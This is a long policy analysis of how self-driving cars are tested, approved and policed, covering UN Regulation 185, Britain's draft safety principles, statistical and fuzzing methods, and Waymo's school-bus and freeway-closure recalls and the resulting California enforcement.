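Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft Regulation 185 concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. Almost anything a car does makes somebody else adjust, so the guidance has to distinguish normal driving from obstruction. A British proposal of April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises, would make clear that a car may join a main road from a ramp, slow down for traffic lights, or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers must change speed. Under that reading, a taxi that waits a minute behind a delivery van would probably comply, but the authority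 would have to decide whether waiting an hour is unreasonable.

The definition of "other road user" is also unsettled. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a car should be able to handle. Some other experts asked whether including animals would mean a car had to respond to insects, and the working group agreed to discuss it further.

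### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain, and divides it into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. For an American robotaxi, one smaller claim might be that it never illegally passes a school bus. The maker could argue that the car recognises buses and their lights, that a formal rule then keeps it behind the bus, and that remote staff can't make it pass. The evidence would be the detection rate on labelled video, the results of test drives, and a demonstration that the software rejects an instruction from staff to pass.

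An assessor should then look for weak points. The video may contain few buses at dusk, or the test drives may have used an older version of the software. The assessor should also check the part of the argument about remote staff, which is easy to forget. Waymo's school-bus violation in Austin happened because remote staff gave the car a wrong answer, and a safety case covering only the software would have missed that risk.

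*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes specific requirements from general ones. For a specific requirement, the maker can submit a table listing each test and whether the car passed. For a general requirement, such as avoiding reasonably foreseeable collisions, the maker also needs to provide a convincing argument supported by numbers.

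The maker writes the safety case and wants the approval, so it has little reason to look hard for hazards that would delay the launch. An assessor who only reads the safety case will mostly check the hazards it mentions. Assessors would do better to write their own list of ways the car could break the law or hurt someone before they read the safety case, and then check whether it covers each one.

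Cars with learned planners are harder to test. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider special requirements for cars in which one network does everything from sensing to planning. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a network's error or find its cause, so the maker may also struggle to show that it has fixed the error.

### The careful and competent driver

Under Regulation 185, a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". British law has used almost the same phrase for decades to define careless driving, which under the Road Traffic Act 1988 is driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that standard to one incident after hearing what happened, but an approving authority has to apply it in advance to every situation the car might meet.

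One approach is to define a reference driver with a fixed response time and braking rate, and to require the self-driving car to avoid any crash that this driver would avoid. Suppose the reference driver takes 1.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car cuts in ahead of it at 12 metres per second. In the same position, the reference driver would lose 9.6 metres of the gap before braking and another 4.6 metres before the speeds matched, for a total of 14.2 metres. If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the self-driving car must avoid a crash.

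If the other car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the reference driver hits it, so a self-driving car that also hits it still meets the standard. But a car that responds in half a second needs only 8.6 metres, so it could have avoided the crash. The reference driver is useful as a minimum, but the authority should also check whether the car did as well as its sensors and brakes allowed. Even the minimum is hard to set, because researchers are still working out which collisions a competent driver would prevent.

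The other approach is to judge behaviour, much as a driving examiner does. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a list of competencies for self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner, a demanding and unusually concrete standard.

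The UN regulation would permit both approaches if a British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), is adopted. Each maker would have to explain how it determined and applied the standard, taking account of differences between countries. The subject is still open and is on the agenda for the UN working group's meeting of 7–11 December 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs).

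### Britain's draft safety principles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes Britain's self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes, and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of that statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June, and the public consultation closed on 9 September.

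The draft sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent human drivers and lists ten principles. The second column below suggests one thing a tester could measure or check for each principle. That column is not part of the draft.

| Draft principle | Possible test |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Share of stop lines at which the car stops in time |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times | Skids and harsh braking per 1,000 miles |
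| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | How early it slows for a child near the kerb |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Following distance on a wet road |
| 5. Behave predictably | Time between signalling and changing lanes |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | Estimated risk to each group of road users |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones | Gap when overtaking a cyclist |
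| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Response to a police officer's hand signals |
| 9. Operate only within its design limits | Whether it stops in time when fog thickens |
| 10. Suit the territory where it operates | Whose driving its training data records |

The tenth principle matters most for learned planners. If a maker uses data from human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are sober and attentive and who obey the rules. A network that copied ordinary traffic, including its rolling stops, would not meet this condition.

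The department chose to judge cars by their behaviour partly because people describe careful driving that way. In six public workshops, participants talked about anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, not about crash rates. An examiner can also observe behaviour before a car goes on sale, whereas collision figures become available only once the cars are on the road. Some people had suggested a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because British trials are too small to produce enough data, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable.

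These are good reasons to reject a target for crashes, but much weaker reasons to reject one for traffic violations. Testers can count how often a car crosses a stop line, either in a trial or on a test track. The government could set maximum rates for the most common violations without waiting for years of collision data.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that matching a careful and competent driver was too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. A report by the consultancy DG Cities also found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The department replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are distracted or impaired. It adds that a higher standard would go beyond the UN regulation and delay the benefits, and that nobody has defined one.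 The last argument is weak, because the department's own call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

The objection that the standard is too vague is stronger. Workshop participants found the phrase ambiguous, and the draft explains it with other ambiguous terms, such as "timely" action and "safe margins". The Highway Code helps in places. For example, it advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. This gives testers a number for the first principle, but somebody still has to choose one for most of the others, including the seventh.

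The department also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. But good behaviour in a test doesn't establish that. A software error at one junction could affect every car in the fleet that passes through, whereas a human driver's occasional mistake there affects one car. The Act therefore also requires the government to assess the fleet's performance every year.

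### Simulation, tracks, roads and fuzzing

Simulation lets a carmaker repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times with small changes. But simulated pedestrians move only as someone programmed them to, and simulated cameras may produce cleaner images than real ones. Testers can check a simulator by staging the same encounter on a track and comparing when the car brakes and where it stops.

On a test track, a team can test the car with real brakes, in real rain and around dummies that it can hit without hurting anyone, but they can stage far fewer encounters in a day than in simulation. On public roads, the car meets situations that nobody thought to program, but testers can't safely arrange for a child to run into the road and may wait months for a particular hazard.

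China's Research Institute of Road Safety, part of the Ministry of Public Security, has combined all three methods into a test of traffic-law compliance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025). The institute divides driving into 12 core tasks, grouped under safety, operation and interaction, and judges the car by 398 criteria. It developed the method after finding that cars in tests obeyed traffic rules inconsistently. Chinese authorities are using the institute's findings to evaluate cars in a pilot project for Level 3 driving.

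A list this detailed has advantages over a general duty to obey the law, because makers know what to prepare for and outsiders can point out what is missing. But a car that meets each criterion separately may still do badly when two conflict, and 398 criteria make 79,003 pairs.

Software can search for some of the missing cases using a technique called fuzzing. A program runs a simulated drive, scores it against a formal rule, changes the scene slightly and runs it again. It keeps the changes that lower the score and continues until the car breaks the rule.

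In this invented example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second approaches a stopped school bus. The car takes half a second to respond after detecting the flashing red lights, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The program varies how far away the bus is when the lights come on and how long a passing truck hides them.

| Distance to bus (m) | Lights hidden (s) | Score: gap left when the car stops (m) |
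|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | +22.5 |
| 40 | 1 | +12.5 |
| 30 | 1 | +2.5 |
| 30 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

In the last run the car stops 2.5 metres past the near end of the bus. An engineer has to decide whether the car was at fault. Here it probably was, since a careful driver would slow down on noticing a stopped school bus, before seeing any red lights. If the lights had come on when the bus was only 10 metres ahead, as in the earlier school-bus example, the fault would be in the formula.

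*LawBreaker*, a tool that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues published in 2022, uses fuzzing to test whether driving software obeys Chinese traffic law. The team wrote the laws as formulas and tested Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator. The tool found 14 violations, and 173 of its test cases caused accidents. Older tools had mostly checked whether the car arrived without a collision, so they could miss a car that broke the law on the way.

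Authorities should probably run fuzzing tests themselves, with scenes the maker has not seen. But a fuzzer searches for scenes that make the car break the law, so its results can't show how often the car would do so in ordinary driving.

### How many miles are enough

Estimating how often a car causes deaths takes an enormous amount of driving. Suppose human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American figure that Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND used in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a self-driving fleet has the same rate *r*, the probability that it drives *m* miles without a death is

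$$P = e^{-rm}$$

To be 95 percent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, the authority needs enough death-free miles to make this probability 5 percent:

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A trial of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 150 years. If one person died during the trial, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. The software would also change many times in that period, so the early miles might be poor evidence of how the latest version drives.

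Violations are much quicker to measure. By the same calculation, an authority needs about 3,000 stops without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a car fails to stop properly at no more than one stop line in 1,000. If each of the 50 cars meets 100 stop lines a day, the trial reaches that number within the first day.

That day's result would still be weak evidence if the cars kept passing the same twenty stop signs. The authority should require a variety of junctions, weather and traffic, and labels from people who don't rely on the car's sensors. Some duties arise too rarely to test in a small trial. If each car meets a school bus with flashing lights once every ten days, 50 cars would take 600 days to reach 3,000 encounters. Simulation and track tests have to provide the rest of the evidence for these duties.

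Near misses may also provide early evidence. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two warning measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead was the better measure, with a score of 0.883, which means it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. That is good enough to spot a change after a software update, but the measure covers only close following, which is one of many ways to drive badly.

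### What crash comparisons show

The best evidence on crashes comes from Waymo, whose fleet has driven far more than any British trial. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company's own staff, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It also found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists.

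A second study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88 percent lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. Insurance records help because they include crashes that nobody reported to the police, but Waymo supplied the data on its own cars.

The reductions are large, and it would be hard to attribute them all to a favourable choice of benchmark. But 56.7 million miles is too few to settle whether the cars reduce deaths. Human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a better than even chance of causing none. The figures also come from one company in a few American cities, and were collected before its cars began driving more assertively.

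The comparison is mostly with average drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones, but British law sets a higher standard. The department mentions evidence that one operator also compares its system with an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted, a benchmark that may be closer to the legal standard.

### Why few crashes don't prove lawful driving

A car can break the law for years without hitting anyone, because most violations don't end in a crash. Suppose one in 100,000 illegal passes of a school bus injures a child. A fleet that made 100 such passes a year would injure a child about once in 1,000 years, so its crash record would look the same as that of a fleet that always stopped. Yet parents and bus drivers rely on every car stopping, and passing the bus is illegal even when no child is crossing.

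Other people also prevent crashes that a self-driving car would otherwise have caused. If a driverless taxi turns across a cyclist's path and the cyclist brakes hard enough to avoid it, the incident does not appear in crash statistics. A fleet could even improve its crash record by being cautious in ways that break the law, such as stopping in a live traffic lane whenever a car was uncertain.

A car can also obey the law and still have a collision counted in its crash record. If it stops at an amber light, for example, a driver behind who expected it to go through may hit it.

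Britain's self-driving test requires a vehicle to travel both safely and legally, and a low crash rate can at most show that it travels safely. To judge legality, an authority needs the number of violations, the number of occasions on which the car could have committed one, and a description of the worst cases. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle agencies, has asked for a central repository for analysing how often automated vehicles break traffic laws. An authority could also require the maker to report the number of violations in its trials before the car is approved.

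## Enforcing the limits once cars are on the road

In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped the car, but there was no driver to ticket. Tests before approval can't rule out every such mistake, so the authorities also need a way to respond once the cars are in service.

An ordinary traffic ticket gives a driver a reason to drive better, because the driver has to pay a fine and could lose their licence after a few more. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for California's DMV, explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that a citation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence. When a robotaxi makes an illegal U-turn, the passenger didn't choose it and remote staff may not have known about it. Only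 the maker can change the software, so Groveman calls the maker the entity responsible for correcting the behaviour.

### The notice of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a self-driving car break traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the maker. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial services, sets out the procedure:

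1. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate, and confirms that the automated driving system was on.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends it to the maker and the DMV within 72 hours.
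3. The maker submits the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer has marked the notice for priority review because the driving seemed to endanger someone. Nobody has to have crashed.
4. The DMV may demand more evidence, such as video, sensor data, and the steering and braking commands.
5. The DMV reviews the incident and decides what, if anything, the maker must correct.

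It may be hard to confirm that the system was on. The rules require driverless cars to have an indicator inside the cabin, but an officer across the junction can't see it. An empty driver's seat doesn't prove that the system was on either, because someone could have been driving the car remotely. The DMV may need the maker's logs to find out.

The rules on notices set no fine, although press reports often call the notice a ticket and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes police citing companies for moving violations. The missing fine matters less than it might seem, because a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company that provides half a million rides a week. But a fine follows more or less automatically from the violation, while a notice has no consequence unless somebody at the DMV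 decides to act on it.

The rules on notices also don't require the DMV to publish them. The DMV should publish how many notices each company receives for each type of violation, alongside the company's mileage, which manufacturers already have to report every quarter. Twenty notices would be alarming for a company that had driven 100,000 miles, but much less so for one that had driven 20 million.

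Police see only a small share of what the cars do, so the DMV can also question a maker about a credible report from the public or a video posted online. The maker has to answer within a reasonable time, or sooner if the DMV suspects an imminent hazard.

A company may be able to defend a violation as necessary for safety. To get a permit, it certifies that its software is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local rules, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users. If an officer reports a car for crossing a solid line, the company could reply that staying in the lane would have been more dangerous. The DMV would then have to decide whether the exception applied, and would have the recording and plenty of time to review it. It would be hard to defend the San Bruno U-turn this way.

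### Acting on the permit

If a maker can't correct a problem, or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The DMV must give 30 days' written notice of an ordinary suspension or revocation, and a maker that asks for a hearing within ten days can have one before the order takes effect.

The DMV can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force in the meantime. Acting before the hearing is sensible when people are at risk, because a mistaken delay could kill someone, which is worse than a company losing three weeks of business to a mistaken restriction.

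The DMV may also suspend a permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if its automated driving system is under an open federal recall. A suspension over a recall can cover only the recalled cars, but for a robotaxi company that may be the whole fleet.

### Orders during an emergency

Firefighters at a burning building can't wait for the DMV to review a notice. Under the same rules, a company's remote staff must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both by telephone and through a voice link in the car. The staff must know what is happening around the car and be able to immobilise it, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it.

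An official can also clear a whole area with a geofencing message, which marks a zone and sets how long the order lasts. The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the zone, and the cars then need time to drive out. A car travelling at 20 mph on clear streets needs another minute and a half to leave from the middle of a zone a mile across. According to the California DMV, a company whose cars violate the order may face restrictions or a suspension.

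An official who wants to use geofencing has to notify the company first, and the company then has up to 30 business days to explain how to send geofencing messages. A fire department that waits until its first big fire to notify the company may not be able to use geofencing during that fire.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, before California's notices existed. The main official response was a recall, in which a maker formally corrects a safety defect under NHTSA's supervision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which opened the recall, contains Waymo's account of the cause.

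Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This caused no known problems at buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road while the red lights were still flashing. The car had detected the bus, but its software ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. A runtime monitor enforcing the school-bus formula would have kept the car stopped regardless of the planner's output, as long as the sensors detected the lights.

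Most cars received the release in mid-September. The first incident that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Nobody issued a citation for it, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October its engineers looked into a rise in such incidents and identified the cause. The company installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last from 14 November, and of no collisions.

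On 2 December, two weeks after every car had the new software, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall didn't repair anything, but the filing, dated 10 December, put the cause, the dates and the promised correction on the public record, which gave NHTSA statements it could hold the company to.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's earlier recall had worked, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations the agency is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to the Reuters report *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times.

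Waymo may have corrected the fault it described, but a car can pass a school bus for other reasons. In the Austin case of January 2026, the car stopped properly and then drove on because remote staff gave it a wrong answer. A recall defined by one software fault doesn't cover that. NHTSA would do better to ask how many loading school buses the fleet encountered after the update and how many it passed, whatever the cause.

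Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called a school-bus violation from that September an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. It may be one for a single car, but if each of 3,067 cars encounters a loading school bus once every ten days, the fleet encounters about 300 a day.

The query was still open in late November 2026. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child's injuries were minor, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, and Waymo says hard braking greatly reduced the impact speed.

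### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public on 12 November 2025. Baron reports that at a press event before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Construction and police activity led to a ban on the cars a year later.

Waymo had also had trouble with closures before. In April 2024, one of its cars pulled into a coned-off area by a Highway 101 on-ramp, and five more followed, along with some human drivers. A safety limit kept the first car from rerouting. Its only other path was the freeway, where Waymo still required a human driver, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

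The dates below come from Waymo's recall filings. Those up to June are in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones are in a Vietnamese newspaper report, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
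| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software of its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight cars fail to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows where its cars may drive |
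| 9 November | Three more cars enter a coned-off construction area |
| 10–11 November | Waymo adds further restrictions |

In the recall filing published by NHTSA, Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. Not recognising the zone is a sensing problem, while recognising it and driving in anyway, to avoid something the car rates as worse, is a problem with how the car ranks its priorities. Because of the "and/or", an outsider can't tell how many of the cars had each fault, and so can't judge whether the remedy was aimed at the right one.

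Waymo's remedy was new software that was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also promised better advance information about planned closures and more help from remote staff.

Elliot Slade's account of a Waymo ride in May suggests why slowing down mattered. He and his fiancée were in the car when it drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. In *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he told CBS News that the car sped up after the signs and flashing lights, and that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

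Waymo's own committees decided when to stop freeway driving and when to start again, and the filing mentions no independent test of the remedy. The filing dates the return to June, but press reports date it later. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that it began in Phoenix on 29 July. The June date may refer to driving without passengers. By September the company had added freeway rides in Austin.

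The DMV became involved after two incidents in November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. A Waymo car drove past the waiting traffic and tried to get round the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it with their cruisers. The Highway Patrol said that it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. The 30-second emergency line had been required for four months, but an officer trying to box in a moving car cannot make a telephone call.

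On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving on California freeways without a human driver, whether for passengers or for testing, and on 17 November it made the order public. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to the DMV, this happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (WOKV, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

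The absence of injuries is a weak defence here, because cones separate traffic from people on foot, and driving between them at speed is safe only if no workers are there. The three cars entered a work area on 9 November, after Waymo had tightened its own limits, which is also good evidence that the company didn't yet understand the problem well enough to contain it.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 19 November Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy, so in the interim it kept the cars off freeways, much as it had narrowed its operating domain after the flooding in San Antonio. The recall probably also gave the DMV grounds to suspend Waymo's permit altogether, but limiting the order to freeways seems right, because nothing in the freeway incidents showed that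 the cars were unsafe at 25 mph on a city street.

At the start of December 2026, Waymo had not announced a return date. It was still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

Waymo filed another recall the same day, for a fault at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The crash that led to it happened on 8 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. A car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, and then crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car drove on without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle. The software had not kept applying the order to stop while the officer was out of sight. The same fault can occur at a school bus when a passing truck blocks the car's view. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, six months after the crash.

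### One update, every car

A ticket changes one driver's behaviour at best, and no campaign aimed at human drivers could match the speed and reach of a software update to a fleet of self-driving cars. In June 2026, Waymo changed the software of 3,871 cars in two weeks.

Software releases can also spread errors across a fleet. Within a few weeks of the August 2025 release, thousands of cars had the same fault in how they responded to school buses, and on 18 May 2026 seven cars made the same mistake with cones. When one self-driving car misreads a row of cones, the DMV should therefore assume that every car with that software would do the same in that spot, and treat a notice about that car as a report about the whole fleet.

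Makers usually try to catch such errors by releasing an update gradually, as Waymo did with its school-bus correction. This works well for common situations but poorly for rare ones. Suppose a new release makes cars illegally pass one in every 1,000 loading school buses they meet, and each car meets such a bus once every ten days. In a trial group of 100 cars, the first violation would take about 100 days to appear on average, compared with about three days across 3,067 cars. The maker would probably finish the trial without seeing a violation and release the faulty update to every car.

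Makers have to use simulation to fill that gap. They should turn each notice, citation and incursion into a permanent test scene that every later release has to pass before it is installed in any car. They should also be ready to reinstall the previous version. The school-bus fault appeared only with the August release, so reinstalling the earlier version would probably have ended it sooner than writing new code did, though the cars would have lost any improvements in that release.

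### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Speed | Evidence needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Days | One officer's observation | A DMV review; no fine |
| Operating restriction | Immediate if the DMV finds an imminent hazard | Enough for that finding, which the company can contest at a hearing | Stops the dangerous driving in one state until the company shows it has fixed the problem |
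| Recall | Weeks or months, though the correction may come first | A safety defect in a group of vehicles | Corrects every affected car in the country, if the remedy works |
| Civil lawsuit | Often years | Proof that the company is legally responsible for someone's harm | Compensation, and pressure on the company to prevent the next case |

Civil lawsuits are of little use against violations that hurt nobody. None of the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall and none of the reported freeway incursions involved a collision, so hardly anyone had grounds to sue. Lawsuits matter more when somebody is badly hurt, because a fine for a violation such as illegal stopping would not compensate the victim. In June 2025 a cyclist sued Waymo over a crash in San Francisco. Baron reports her claim that the car pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and that a passenger then opened a door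 into her path.

California's rules support such claims in two ways. A company must prove that it can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Its cars must also record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before any collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The recording rule may not help a cyclist who swerves and falls without touching the car, because that may not count as a collision.

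Recalls depend heavily on the maker. In both the school-bus and freeway cases, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct the recall, and Waymo described the defect and wrote the remedy. This is reasonable because nobody else knows the software as well, but it means a mistaken diagnosis can go unnoticed until the cars repeat the violation.

An operating restriction is the strongest of these tools for an urgent problem. The DMV acted five days after the incident on Interstate 280, without having to know what was wrong with the software. The order also puts the burden of proof on Waymo. After the May incidents, Waymo returned to freeways once it was satisfied with its own fix, but this time it has to satisfy the DMV first.

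The DMV's public statement gives no figure for how reliably the cars must respond to closures before they can return. Measuring that reliability requires knowing how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. Waymo could cite a rate of about one incursion for every 260,000 trips, based on 11 incursions in 40 days at half a million trips a week, but that rate is nearly meaningless because most of those trips never went near a closed freeway lane.

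If the cars encountered about 300 closures in a row without entering one, that would give 95 percent confidence that they enter no more than one in 100, by the same calculation as for stop lines. One in 1,000 would be a better target for lanes with people working in them, and showing that would take about 3,000 closures. Waymo can encounter some of these on its supervised drives and stage others on a test track, with cones, patrol cars and work trucks, by day and at night. If the specialist at the wheel has to steer the car away from a closed lane, the car should be counted as having entered it.

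## Dividing authority among makers, governments, police and passengers

In California, state agencies decide whether and where self-driving taxis may operate. The state's DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California in November 2026, but a city could not have barred the company from even a residential street that was open to other traffic. Other countries divide these powers differently.

| Power | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
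|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the car onto the road | Transport secretary authorises it | Federal vehicle authority approves it | Maker certifies it; some states also require a permit | Industry ministry approves models; cities permit trials |
| Setting where it may drive | Transport secretary, in the authorisation | State authority approves the operating area | Maker proposes; states such as California can restrict | City |
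| Answering for how it drives | The company named in the authorisation | Holder, maker and technical supervisor, each for set duties | Varies by state; the maker in California | Varies by city; in Shenzhen, first the owner or manager |
| Local say over a taxi service | Licensing authority must consent | Local authority usually licenses taxis | Varies by state; none in California | City issues the permits |

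### Britain and Germany

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes one company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. If the car can travel with nobody aboard who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee it, as the law firm SHMA explains. One company may hold both roles.

According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary's authorisation must specify for each self-driving feature whether someone has to be in charge, how the feature switches on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which it passes the self-driving test.

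The person in the driving seat of such a car is the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it while the feature is on. Under section 47 of the Act, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the police can't prosecute the user-in-charge, but the government can order the company to correct the fault, make amends or pay a penalty.

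The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user doesn't do so in the allotted time. The user also still counts as the driver for other purposes, and has to make sure, for example, that the car is insured. Many disputes will probably concern the seconds around a handover, and the best evidence of when the car made its request will be the company's log.

Because of the immunity, people also need to know which cars it covers. Someone who reads a newspaper while using ordinary driver assistance is still the legal driver and can be prosecuted. From 7 January 2027, new regulations will restrict how companies market automated vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

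Much of this system isn't running yet. The government plans to implement the whole Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. But the part on permits for passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records. A service that resembles a taxi or minicab needs the consent of the local licensing authority, so Transport for London can refuse a robotaxi service in London.

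German law divides responsibility among the car's maker, its holder and a technical supervisor. The maker must show the federal vehicle authority that the car meets the technical requirements and that its electronics and radio links are secure against attack. The holder, who keeps the car and uses it on their own account, must maintain it and provide the supervisor. The supervisor decides on the manoeuvres a stopped car proposes, can switch the system off, and contacts the passengers when the car has stopped itself.

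If the car injures someone, the holder is generally liable even if not at fault, as with any car in Germany. The victim can claim from the holder's insurer without first establishing whether the software, the maintenance or the supervisor caused the crash. However, the supervisor may have to decide whether to approve an unlawful manoeuvre using only the data that the maker's car has sent. For example, a supervisor who approves passing a van because the cameras missed a cyclist had little chance of making a better decision.

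### Federal and state power in the United States

American law has long divided authority over driving between the federal government, which regulates how makers build vehicles, and the states, which license drivers and write traffic laws. In a self-driving car, the driver is software built into the vehicle. A rule about when that software may cross a solid line is therefore both a traffic law and a vehicle performance standard, so both levels of government can claim authority over it.

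More than half the states have laws on self-driving vehicles, but there are still no clear nationwide safety rules, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*. Raviv (2026), in *Rules of the Road*, argues that federal regulators already have the authority to write such rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration has started work on requirements for how the cars behave on the road.

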